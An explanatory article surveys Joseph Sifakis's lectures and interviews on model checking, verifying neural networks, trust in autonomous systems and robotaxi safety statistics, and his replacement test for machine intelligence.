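# Joseph Sifakis's interviews and public lectures on AI and trust since 2018

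## Who is Joseph Sifakis, and where has he spoken about AI?

Joseph Sifakis (born 1946) is a Greek-French computer scientist from Heraklion, Crete. He shared the 2007 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson for model checking, an automatic way to check whether a hardware or software design meets its specification. He founded Verimag, a Grenoble laboratory for safety-critical systems such as flight controls, and directed it for 13 years, according to the National Academy of Sciences. Since 2018, most of his public lectures and interviews have been about machines that take over a human's job, such as self-driving cars, and what grounds there are for trusting them.

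Sifakis gave the fullest account of his career to Calude (2019) in Athens on 6 September 2019, in *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis*, a conversation of about two hours for the ACM, which awards the prize. He studied electrical engineering in Athens and left Greece in 1970, during the military dictatorship, on a passport valid for three months. He enrolled in theoretical physics at Grenoble, saw his first computer there, switched to computer science the same year, and then lived in France for four years without papers. His 1979 doctoral thesis was mainly about model checking. The examiners liked the mathematics but doubted that it had any use, and one objected that finite-state programs do not exist. Sifakis conceded the point about programs, looked for something that was finite, and found communication protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages.

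Verimag followed in 1993. Its early industrial partners included Aérospatiale, later part of Airbus, which wanted guarantees for its flight software. Sifakis held a chair at EPFL in Lausanne from 2011 to 2016. He started his present post, as distinguished professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, on 7 January 2019, according to *Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis* (Edwards, 2019). Many of his later interviews are with Chinese media.

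### How model checking works

In this example, a crossing has two traffic lights, each either red or green. GR means the first is green and the second is red, so the four conceivable states are RR, GR, RG and GG. The property to check is that the lights are never both green. The controller starts in RR and has four possible moves: RR→GR, GR→RR, RR→RG and RG→RR.

The checker collects every state the system can reach. It begins with the starting state, adds whatever lies one move away, and repeats until nothing new turns up:

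- S₀ = {RR}
- S₁ = {RR, GR, RG}
- S₂ = {RR, GR, RG}, the same as S₁, so the search stops.

GG is not in the set, so the property holds. This is a proof rather than a test, because no sequence of moves, however long, can leave those three states. Sifakis describes the procedure as computing a fixed point. The computation has to end because the set can only grow and there are finitely many states to add.

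Now suppose a programmer lets the second light turn green regardless of the first, which adds the move GR→GG. The second round of the search then finds GG, and the checker returns the path that led there, RR→GR→GG. This path, called the counterexample, shows the engineer how to reproduce the fault.

Before model checking, researchers mostly verified programs by constructing a proof from the program's text. Sifakis told Calude that success depended on how clever the person doing the proof was. Exhaustive search doesn't require that cleverness, but the computer must be able to handle all the states. Every extra light doubles the number of states, so ten lights have 1,024 and twenty have 1,048,576. The first tool from Sifakis's group could handle about 20,000 states, enough for fourteen lights but not for fifteen. A modern computer can easily handle a million states, but 300 lights would have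 about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion problem.

### What he told the ACM in 2019

By the mid-1990s Sifakis had concluded that verification was "somehow hopeless" as the only basis for building complex systems, and he left the field he had helped to create. The size of these systems was part of the problem, but engineers also find it very hard to say what they require of a complex system, let alone write it as a formula. They almost never build one from scratch, and instead modify an architecture that has worked for decades. When hardware and software interact, it is hard even to model the system.

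His alternative was correctness by construction, which means building a system from structures already known to enforce a property. He gave Calude the example of the token ring, a network in which machines pass around a single token and only the machine holding it may transmit. At the crossing, a light would be allowed to turn green only while it held the token. No two lights could then be green at once, whether there were two lights or 300, and no search would be needed.

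Sifakis judged machine learning by the same standard. He ranked knowledge by how far one can rely on it, with mathematics at the top, then scientific knowledge, which models explain, then bare generalisations from facts. In his view, the output of a machine-learning system belongs with the generalisations because nobody can explain how the system arrived at it, and as a systems engineer he would not call it trustworthy. People trust a bridge because there is a theory of bridges. This standard is stricter than the one people use in most of life. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it works. Evidence from use can support trust without a theory, although it takes a lot of evidence when a failure would be rare and deadly.

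Sifakis said the big challenge for computing was autonomy. A thermostat or a lift is only automated, because it has one simple goal or a few. An autonomous system replaces a person in a role. It has to manage many goals that may conflict, deal with a complicated physical environment and cooperate with people. He split this work into four functions. Perception identifies objects, such as a pedestrian, reflection builds a model of the surroundings, goal management decides which aims to pursue together, and planning turns them into actions. He thought machine learning was very good at perception. He said decisions could come from explicit models and should not be left to learning, although some companies wanted that. He has since recommended a hybrid design along these lines, in which engineers combine learned parts with parts they can verify.

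Sifakis said an independent body should handle certification, because a builder who certifies his own product can cheat. He called the self-certification of Tesla cars in the United States "like a joke". He added that even an independent inspector could not apply existing safety standards to a learned system if the law required it, because those standards assume a model-based design.

Sifakis dismissed the singularity, the idea that computers will at some point overtake human intelligence, as "a completely crazy idea", and said computers handled symbols without understanding them. He held that approaching the human mind would require formalising natural language, "a challenge in which we have failed so far". That view has aged badly in one respect, because language models came to write fluent prose within a few years without anyone formalising natural language first. He also said that a computer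 could not, for the moment, completely replace a teacher, a doctor or even a driver. Robotaxis now carry passengers in limited areas with nobody at the wheel, though he had allowed for that kind of gradual, restricted progress.

### Can anyone verify a neural network?

Six years later, at a sustainability conference in Shanghai held on 16–18 October 2025, Sifakis distinguished more sharply between his own method, model checking, and current AI. According to Wu, a reporter for *21st Century Business Herald* who heard him there, Sifakis said that model checking starts from a mathematical model of a system's behaviour, and that nobody can extract such a model from a neural network. "We don't know how to apply Model Checking techniques to AI system," he said. Wu's account also mentions specifications such as "never harm humans", but the quotation marks are incomplete and the examples may be Wu's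 own.

In his claim about models, Sifakis probably means a model at the level of concepts. Taken literally, the claim would be odd, because a trained network is a mathematical function that the file of its weights defines completely. In 2019 he had asked Calude whether someone given a laptop and instruments to monitor every signal in it could find out which function it was computing. "That's hopeless," he said. An engineer working on a traffic controller knows which variable stands for "green", but a network that drives a car has no identifiable variable for "pedestrian", so the engineer has no variable to use in writing a property about pedestrians.

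Some researchers get around this by stating properties of the network's inputs and outputs only. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared thirteen programs that try to determine whether every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output. The sets are usually infinite, so the programs cannot check inputs one by one, and the best of them compute bounds instead.

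A toy example is the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 for x between 0 and 1. Each term is at most 1, which only proves that y is at most 2. Splitting the range at 0.5 gives a tighter bound. In the lower half, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1; in the upper half, these limits are swapped. So y is at most 1.5 in both halves, and two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs. The leading tools use tighter bounds and often split on whether a particular neuron is on or off. This brings back state explosion, since 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, but a good bound can cover a huge number of them at once.

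Networks of that size are used in a serious application, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks, runs took from seconds to days and some never finished; the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check. Another group of problems is even closer to model checking. It has nine control tasks with networks of one to four thousand parameters, and the tools must show that a safety condition holds in every state of a bounded space, with the physics of the controlled system included. The claim that "we don't have the models" is wrong for controllers like these.

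The limits of verification appear quickly as networks grow. For the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the tools check only whether small changes to the pixels of one particular picture can alter the answer. The proposers cut the vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind chatbots, down to two or three layers, and these reduced versions classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even on six classifiers trained specifically to be provable, the strongest tool left 2,994 of 60,000 checks unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. The best of the six was right on 83.5% of images, but both right and provably stable under tiny changes on only 66.0%. The competition's language task uses a classifier with 128 hidden neurons, which sorts sentences after a much larger, unverified model has turned them into numbers.

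Ladner and colleagues themselves call the verification of neural networks an open problem. So Sifakis's claim was too strong for small networks but about right for the systems his audience had in mind. A faster verifier would not solve the whole problem, because nobody knows how to write "never harm humans" as a condition on inputs and outputs.

### Lectures and interviews since 2018

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum brings prizewinners in mathematics and computing together with young researchers each year. The titles below come from the Forum's *Joseph Sifakis*, and the exact 2018 dates come from Verimag's *Publications since 1995*.

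- 15 April 2018, Thessaloniki: talk at the MeTRiD workshop (video).
- 27 September 2018, Heidelberg: "Autonomous Systems – A Rigorous Architectural Characterization" (video).
- 12 March 2019, Shenzhen: SUSTech publishes its interview on autonomous systems.
- 6 September 2019, Athens: ACM oral history (full transcript).
- 2019, Heidelberg: "Can We Trust Autonomous Systems? Boundaries and Risks" (video).
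- 2020, Heidelberg, online: "Why is it so hard to make self-driving cars?" (video).
- 2021, Heidelberg: panel on ethical, societal and environmental implications (video).
- 2022, Heidelberg: panel with Vinton Cerf and Leslie Lamport, among others (video).
- 2023, Heidelberg: contributions to two sessions with other laureates (video).
- 2023, Vienna: talks on machine intelligence; TU Wien's *Joseph Sifakis* introduces the speaker.
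- 6 December 2023, Paris, online: talk on testing machine intelligence, with an abstract in Université Paris Cité's *Joseph Sifakis*.
- March 2024, China Development Forum: remarks on China and autonomous AI, which Science and Technology Daily (2025) quotes.
- 2025, Singapore: speaker at a meeting for young researchers, as listed in Global Young Scientists Summit's *Joseph Sifakis*.
- October 2025, Shanghai: the statement on model checking and neural networks (press report).
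- Autumn 2025, Shenzhen: lecture summarised by Cremin (2025), in *Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis discusses bringing AI into autonomous systems*.
- 26 December 2025, *China Daily*: two video interviews, one on delegating judgment by Li, Zheng and Cheng (2025), in *Dialogue with Turing Award winner*, the other on common sense by Li, Cheng and Zheng (2025), in *Turing Award winner*.
- 23 July 2026, *Athens Voice*: interview in Greek on the philosophy and ethics of AI by Alkis Gounaris, Γούναρης (2026), in *Ιωσήφ Σηφάκης*.
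- 21 October 2026, China: interview with *The Paper* on AI safety and liability by Wu Yuli, 吴 (2026), in *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*.

Some of these records are much better evidence than others. The transcript and the videos preserve what he said, including his hesitations. An abstract is normally in the speaker's own words, so it is good evidence of what he meant to claim, but poor evidence of how he argued for it. Slides have the same weakness and also omit the qualifications a speaker adds aloud.

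Translated press reports need the most care. Edwards writes that Sifakis met Clarke and Emerson in 1981 and developed model checking with them, but the ACM transcript places the method in his thesis two years earlier. Edwards's article also quotes him as saying that the biggest challenge for autonomous systems is "security". If the quotation was translated through Chinese, he may have said "safety", because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, and the two are different problems for an engineer. The October 2026 interview is mostly indirect speech in Chinese. Such reports are good enough to establish which position he took, especially when two outlets report the same one months apart, but they can't support an argument that depends on a single word.

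## When does he say an autonomous system can be trusted?

In his 2018 Heidelberg lecture, *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis complained that the debate about self-driving cars was almost entirely about AI and learning techniques. He wanted to define autonomy by what a system does, regardless of how it is built. His definition has five functions, the four he later listed for Calude and one more. A few months later he told Edwards that autonomy takes "a wide range of general intelligence, not just chess". A chess robot also plans and changes its goals, but its board is static and the pieces are easy to identify.

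Sifakis defined the functions one by one in *Autonomous Systems* (2019), the slides for a talk in Milan. He and David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, later applied them to a car in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022).

### A car at a junction

Suppose a driverless car has to turn right at a green light, with a van ahead of it and a pedestrian at the kerb of the side street. Perception identifies the light, the van and the pedestrian from camera images and other signals, usually with neural networks. Reflection builds a model of the scene, with each object's position, speed and the moves it could make next. It uses stored knowledge, such as how fast a van of that type can accelerate. Goal management then selects the goals that are compatible at that moment. The car may be able to both avoid a collision and turn the corner, but it may have to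 set aside the goal of arriving on time. Planning turns the selected goals into commands for the brakes, motor and steering.

The fifth function handles situations the designers did not foresee. If a burst pipe has flooded the side street, the car has to add the flood to its knowledge and perhaps set a new goal, such as finding another route. Sifakis called this function self-awareness or self-adaptation in 2018 and 2019, and knowledge management in the paper with Harel. The car goes through the whole cycle about ten times a second.

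The slides treat planning as a search through possible states, much like model checking, except that the car makes some of the moves and the world makes the others. A plan must work whatever the world does. At the junction, the car can keep its speed or slow down, and the pedestrian can stay or step out. Keeping speed could end in a collision, so the search rejects it, even if the pedestrian will probably stay. Slowing down is safe because the car can then stop if the pedestrian steps out and go if not. It is difficult to choose which moves to include in the model, because too few make the plans unsafe and too many keep the car from ever turning.

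### Trustworthiness and criticality

In *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?* (2019), Sifakis compares a system's trustworthiness with the criticality of its task to determine when people should rely on it. Trustworthiness is the system's ability to behave as expected despite errors, breakdowns, attacks and other mishaps. Criticality is how severe the consequences are if the system does the task wrongly. He says people can trust a simple automated system if its trustworthiness matches the criticality of its task.

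His diagram plots trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and criticality on the vertical axis, with a frontier separating tasks for machines from tasks for people. His examples include targeted advertising and brain surgery. A badly chosen advert does little harm, so a mediocre system may handle targeted advertising. An error in brain surgery can kill, so human surgeons should do it until an extremely trustworthy system exists.

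The diagram is a reasonable way to explain the idea, but nobody could use it to approve a car, because both axes run from 0 to 1 without units. Suppose a wasted advert costs one cent and a fatal crash costs ten million dollars, a billion times as much. For both systems to have the same expected loss per decision, the driving system must fail a billion times less often. If the advertising system is wrong half the time and is placed at 0.5, the driving system must be placed at 0.9999999995. Nearly every difference that matters between critical systems would fall within the thickness of the line at the diagram's right-hand edge.

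The diagram also has no axis for how well people would do the same task. A reader of SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics* (2019), an eyewitness report of the lecture, wondered why the label "Trusted Human" stood where system trustworthiness was low. Presumably Sifakis meant that people should do whatever machines can't yet do reliably, but that only makes sense if people do it better. In the slides, he does note that the public forgives human error more readily than machine failure, and he calls this a bias.

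For complex critical tasks, the system must also work well with its human operators, which Sifakis calls symbiotic behaviour, and someone has to decide how to divide the work. A car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over needs a driver who is still paying attention. Today's driverless taxis divide the work differently. Waymo's remote staff give its cars extra information in confusing situations, but the cars keep driving themselves.

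### Four complaints about car makers

SciLogs lists four complaints from the 2019 lecture. Car makers had adopted black-box, end-to-end machine learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into actions, instead of designing for safety from the start. They thought statistics were enough evidence. Public authorities let them certify their own vehicles. The car makers also changed critical software through updates, in Tesla's case perhaps every month.

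Sifakis contrasted this with aviation. According to his slides, nobody may modify a certified aircraft, not even its chips, so manufacturers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated fifty years of production.

Aviation is less strict than Sifakis made it sound. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing rewrote flight-control software on the existing design, and the American regulator cleared the model to fly again in 2020. Boeing's own employees had done much of the original certification work on the regulator's behalf. Still, Boeing needed approval before the changed aircraft could carry passengers, while car makers can usually send out software updates without it.

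### What would a hundred million miles prove?

Sifakis caricatured the statistical argument for safety as "I've driven a hundred million miles without accident. Okay that means it's safe." Whether the argument is bad depends on what counts as an accident.

This is a bad argument when applied to deaths. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death, that is about 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

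American drivers already do better than that. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives their rate as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. NHTSA (2026) estimated 1.10 for the whole of 2025. A fleet with the early-2026 rate would drive 100 million miles without a death more than a third of the time. It would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than that of American drivers.

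However, a fleet that literally drove a hundred million miles without any accident, which no company has done, would clearly be much better than human drivers at avoiding crashes. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), so they would have about 400 over that distance.

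Software updates weaken the statistics, because miles driven with last year's software are only indirect evidence about this month's. Waymo mostly pools its software versions when it publishes crash rates, since splitting them would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. Its fleet had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million through March, so the fleet was covering roughly 17 million a month. If Waymo replaced its software monthly, the upper bound on a version's death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles even if it had caused no deaths. Sifakis's complaints about updates and about statistics therefore reinforce each other.

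### Why self-driving is hard, and the hybrid answer

Sifakis said that by 2020 the companies' forecasts of self-driving cars "around the corner" had gone "utterly wrong". In *Why is it so hard to make self-driving cars?*, he blamed the task more than the companies. A self-driving car has to understand changing situations in an unpredictable environment, manage conflicting goals and interact safely with people. He argued that neither of the two available ways to build one was good enough.

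Safety engineers traditionally list everything that can go wrong and provide a way to detect, contain and recover from each fault. This works in an aircraft or a factory, but on the road the list becomes unmanageable. Sifakis and Harel cite a typology of 37 failures for light vehicles, many of them hard to analyse because they result from chance events or from what people and animals do. A separate catalogue for autonomous vehicles has 176 types of hazard. Engineers usually guarantee that the system survives any single harmful event, but two hazards can occur together, and 176 types make 15,400 possible pairs.

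End-to-end learning avoids the list, but it leaves little to check the system against. Nobody writes down what distinguishes a dog from a cat before training a network to tell them apart, so there is no specification to verify the network against.

The hybrid design uses neural networks for perception and leaves decisions to components built from explicit models. For example, the slides cite a safe-distance rule from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. In a simplified version, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car covers 10 metres during its half-second reaction time, then brakes at 5 m/s² or harder, which takes at most another 40 metres. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², so it travels at least 25 metres before stopping. A gap of 10 + 40 − 25 = 25 metres is therefore enough. Given these assumptions, no sequence of braking can cause a collision,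 and this can be established without road tests.

But the proof depends on perception. If the network fails to detect the car in front, a perfect distance rule won't help. Sifakis and Harel accept this and propose "relative verification", which proves the conventional parts correct assuming the learned parts are. They add that correctness for a learned part would presumably be defined in terms of probabilities. So hybrid design reduces how much of the system needs statistical evidence, but perception, where errors such as missed pedestrians and misread signs occur, still needs it.

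For hazards that nobody predicted, they describe a safeguard that works while the system is running. A simple, trusted monitor checks the output of an untrusted system, such as a neural network, against a few essential rules. If the output breaks a rule, the monitor switches control to a trusted backup that provides a minimal service, such as bringing the car to a stop. It can switch back when the main system recovers. The monitor and backup are much easier to verify than the network itself. However, stopping is not always safe on a busy road.

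The paper names Waymo as a company with an end-to-end solution, but Waymo describes its system differently. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has moved from many specialised networks to fewer, larger ones, but says it tried the pure approach and found too few safeguards. This is useful support for Sifakis from a company he had criticised, though it also suits Waymo, whose rivals Tesla, Wayve and Waabi hope to catch up by using end-to-end networks.

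### Simulated miles and missing scenarios

Sifakis returned to the subject in October 2026, when CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company, launched a research project on robotaxi stops. He spoke to *The Paper* and to Xiao Yisi of the business outlet Yicai (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思：百亿英里仿真里程证明不了Robotaxi安全*). He had been chief scientific adviser to CaoCao's innovation centre since June, so he was judging an industry while advising one of its companies.

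Sifakis dismissed some American companies' claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident as technically meaningless. He had raised a similar doubt about Waymo's simulations in 2019, when the figure was 7 billion. A simulated mile is evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the road. 吴 reported in *The Paper* that Sifakis wanted companies to disclose the scenarios, the weather and the system configuration, and to relate the results to real driving.

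His deeper objection is that simulated driving tests have no coverage criteria. Testers of ordinary software can require their tests to run every branch of the program at least once, and can measure how many branches remain. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous traffic situations. A billion simulated trips don't show that a car can handle them, because every trip could be down the same quiet street. Without coverage criteria, he told Xiao, there is no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe.

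Sifakis counted about 15 manoeuvres in driving and said that engineers could verify each separately but would then have to verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres make 225 ordered pairs and 759,375 sequences of five, even without varying the traffic or the weather. CaoCao's project starts with a small part of this problem, picking up and dropping off passengers.

He also said that cars need "social intelligence" as well as the ability to avoid collisions. A car that pursues only its own progress through a traffic jam can get in everyone's way, and one that responds badly to an approaching ambulance can delay it without hitting anything. In an example from his paper with Harel, four cars arrive at a four-way stop together, each obeys the right-of-way rule exactly, and all four wait forever. A proof that each car is safe would not reveal this problem. He told *The Paper*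 that robotaxis may handle situations that people find hard and then fail at easy ones, which confuses and irritates other road users.

### What the crash records add

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to test part of this argument. Over 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its percentages imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. With three crashes instead of none, the 3 in the 3/n formula becomes about 7.8, so the upper bound on Waymo's rate is roughly 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

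Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The human rates come from police records for the same areas, adjusted for where the taxis drive. The results have also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes, and that a 2025 study at 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

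There is also outside evidence from *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the narratives of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (1.28 against 4.06 crashes per million miles). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction, at 90%. The two comparisons count different crashes, and Waymo notes that people fail to report crashes more often in some places than in others. The finding that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers looks solid,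 but the size of the reduction depends on the method.

These numbers are good evidence against the claim that statistics cannot establish safety without a theory of coverage. Dangerous situations arise in real traffic in roughly their natural proportions, so researchers can count injuries without first listing the situations. The evidence is strong for serious injuries on the streets where Waymo drives. It does not vindicate end-to-end learning, since Waymo rejects the pure form of it, and Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the driverless vehicles they studied.

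Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a verdict on deaths. Even a record with no deaths over 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the current national rate. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways and appreciable snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. People also make their mistakes separately, while a faulty update could put the same mistake into every car on the same day. A good average over past years is weak evidence about that risk.

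Crash counts are an even weaker measure of social intelligence. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance isn't counted unless there is a collision. The counts do give one hint about how other drivers cope with robotaxis, because front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, against a sixth in the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often. Both rates are lower than for human drivers, so the high share of front-to-rear collisions doesn't show that robotaxis confuse the drivers behind them more than people do.

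Some critics object to comparing self-driving cars with human drivers. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier relays the argument that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying the patients would have died of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. The objection is strongest before a launch, when the new software or the new city has no crash record. Waymo says it decides whether to launch using a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, and later uses crash statistics to check it. Sifakis's demand for coverage criteria applies to those tests, and a low injury rate in Phoenix does not meet that demand for a city with snow.

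## What has he said about machine intelligence since ChatGPT appeared?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In two Vienna talks in 2023, Sifakis turned from cars to the wider question of how close machines are to human intelligence and how anyone could tell. His slides for the 3 July talk, *AI: Today and Tomorrow* (2023), describe a "mythology" about the "ultra-intelligence" of machines, in which machines surpass people and may end up keeping them as pets. He blamed the media and large technology companies for the optimism behind it. He granted that machines already beat people at games and many other tasks, but held that they could not surpass people in situational awareness, adapting to change or creative thinking.

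In the second talk, *AI: Where We Are, Where Are We Going?* (16 November 2023), he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "an ill-defined term" and complained that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind expect machine learning to eventually achieve it. He contrasted this with the goal of human-level intelligence, which requires people to agree on what human intelligence is and how to compare a machine with it. He took his own definition of intelligence from a dictionary: the ability to learn, understand and think logically. In July he had used the term AGI himself, describing autonomous systems as a big step towards it, so he seems to object more to relying on machine learning to reach AGI than to the goal itself.

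Sifakis proposed looking beyond chatbots. A chatbot is an assistant, which answers a user. AI can also monitor a system and warn of trouble, or control it, as a car's autopilot does. Sifakis expected monitors and controllers to matter far more than assistants. He wanted engineers to build them by hybrid design, and thought a central research problem was connecting symbolic knowledge, such as a right-of-way rule, with sensory data, such as a camera image. He also said that the transition from automation to autonomy "cannot be progressive", because it needs a new scientific foundation. Robotaxi companies have nevertheless expanded one city at a time.

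### The replacement test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Sifakis objects that the verdict is subjective and that the choice of questions can favour either side. A conversation also reveals nothing about movement or most social behaviour.

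His alternative, which first appeared in his paper with Harel, is to ask whether one system can successfully replace another at a task in a given context. He presented this replacement test in an online talk on 6 December 2023 (abstract in Université Paris Cité, 2023). The task can be anything, and the Turing test is the special case in which the task is conversation. The comparison also works in both directions, so a person is as intelligent as a cleaning robot if the person can replace the robot and meet the same cleaning standard.

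Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, gives the formal version. Let C be the context, t a test case and P the criterion for success, and write C[S](t) for what system S does in case t. Then S₁ can replace S₂ if, for every t,

P(t, C[S₂](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S₁](t)).

In words, S₁ must succeed in every case in which S₂ succeeds.

Suppose a bus driver and a machine each drive the same 1,000 trips on a fixed route, and success means arriving without a collision. The driver fails on trips 1 to 4 and the machine only on trip 5. Under this definition, neither can replace the other, because each failed on a trip where the other succeeded, even though the machine had a quarter as many failures. A single mistake that a person would have avoided is enough to fail a machine, however good its average. No robotaxi could pass, and crash rates would be irrelevant. Sifakis suggests a looser version,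 which would estimate the probability that two systems are equivalent, but he adds that the lack of coverage criteria for driving is a problem for this version.

If the context changes from the fixed route to any road, the test cases include mountain passes, snow and villages without lane markings. If the machine won't drive in snow and the person gets through, the machine fails, although neither of them has changed. So nobody can say whether a machine is as intelligent as a human driver without specifying the roads and the weather. 吴 reports that in October 2026 Sifakis made the same distinction about robotaxis, treating running in a limited area and running safely anywhere as two different questions.

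The test is useful because anyone who claims "human-level" performance must name the task and the conditions. It is less useful as a definition of intelligence, since a pocket calculator would pass by replacing a clerk at multiplication. Sifakis accepts this and concludes that there are many intelligences, each tied to a task. To compare machines with people overall, he would use a set of tasks characteristic of human skills. He doesn't list them, so his benchmark is not yet much better defined than AGI.

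He also has a theoretical argument against testing by conversation. Messages of limited length are finite in number, so a table could in principle hold a good answer to each one, and a machine that merely looked up answers would pass. Nobody will ever build the table, because 26 letters and a space give about 10¹⁴³ messages of 100 characters. Sifakis says driving avoids this problem because positions and speeds vary continuously. But a car's computer receives digitised readings, and a trip of limited length can produce only finitely many sequences of them, so an equally impractical table could in principle drive the car.

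His practical objection to testing chatbots is stronger. Nobody can state exactly which answers to an open question are acceptable, or measure how much of a language a set of questions covers. He therefore considered giving language models the exams that people take. He expected them to pass as well as students do, but warned that a small change in a question can change a network's answer. His objection applies to essays much more than to mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

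### Common sense, and two names for the goal

Sifakis says machines lack common sense, by which he means a model of the world that a person builds and updates throughout life. His usual example is a stop sign partly covered in snow. A driver sees some red at the right height on a post at a junction, and the model fills in the rest. Information flows up from the eyes to the model and back down to shape what the driver sees. He says a neural network, by contrast, must be trained on every variation.

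That last claim is too strong. Researchers routinely test image classifiers on pictures that were not in the training data, and the classifiers would be useless if they failed on all of them. Adversarial examples, which he cites in the 2023 paper, are better evidence. A network misclassifies these images after changes too slight for a person to see. The July slides also include a series of pictures that people instantly recognise as an aircraft accident. Sifakis thought a machine might identify the objects in each picture but could not infer what had happened. General-purpose models that accept images can now make such inferences.

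He kept to this position in 2025. In Science and Technology Daily's *Right Way to AI*, he dismissed the singularity as baseless, said AI was in its "infancy" and described chatbots as calculating word probabilities without understanding. He called AGI mostly a technology-company buzzword. But he also said machine intelligence would be near the human level once engineers could reliably build systems that replace people, and he described this as the leap from narrow AI to AGI. The newspaper edited the piece from a Chinese original, so the inconsistent use of "AGI" may not be entirely his. Cremin reports that at SUSTech on 30 October 2025, he said autonomous systems approaching human-level intelligence would take sustained long-term effort. Two months later he told Li and colleagues that AI could not truly compete with people without common-sense knowledge.

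In his slides for a talk in Athens on 11 March 2026, Sifakis separates the two goals more clearly. He uses AGI to mean surpassing people in nearly all cognitive functions by machine learning alone, and human-level intelligence to mean machines that understand the world, combine knowledge and achieve goals. He writes that the two differ because human intelligence is not just a collection of unrelated functions. For example, three separate systems might beat specialists at diagnosis, scheduling and ordering supplies, but a hospital would still need someone to decide what to do when all three systems' plans required the same nurse.

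The distinction is reasonable, but he makes it easier to draw by including "machine learning alone" in his definition of AGI. AGI is usually defined by what a machine must be able to do, with the method left open, so most people who use the term would count a machine that could run the whole hospital. His own goal has a different problem, because it requires understanding, which he acknowledges the replacement test can't detect. He cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book.

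### An agent with a readable memory

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026), Sifakis compares three ways of giving agents the ability to reason. The first is to make models bigger, which he calls a "technically unfounded gamble", though the only reference he gives for this is a personal communication. The second is to train networks that predict how the world will change. He thinks this is valuable but insufficient, because a prediction doesn't determine what an agent should do. He favours the third, which is to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic.

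The case for combining neural networks with rules extends the one for hybrid design. Networks interpret images and speech, while rules can enforce what Sifakis calls invariant goals, such as never colliding, which must always hold, unlike transient goals such as parking. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, maximises the average reward. Suppose a careful manoeuvre always earns 10 points, while a faster one earns 12 but causes a crash once in a thousand times, which loses 1,000 points. The faster one averages about 11, so the system learns to prefer it. An explicit rule against collisions would exclude it before any averaging. A larger penalty would also fix this example, but it would guarantee nothing in situations the training did not cover.

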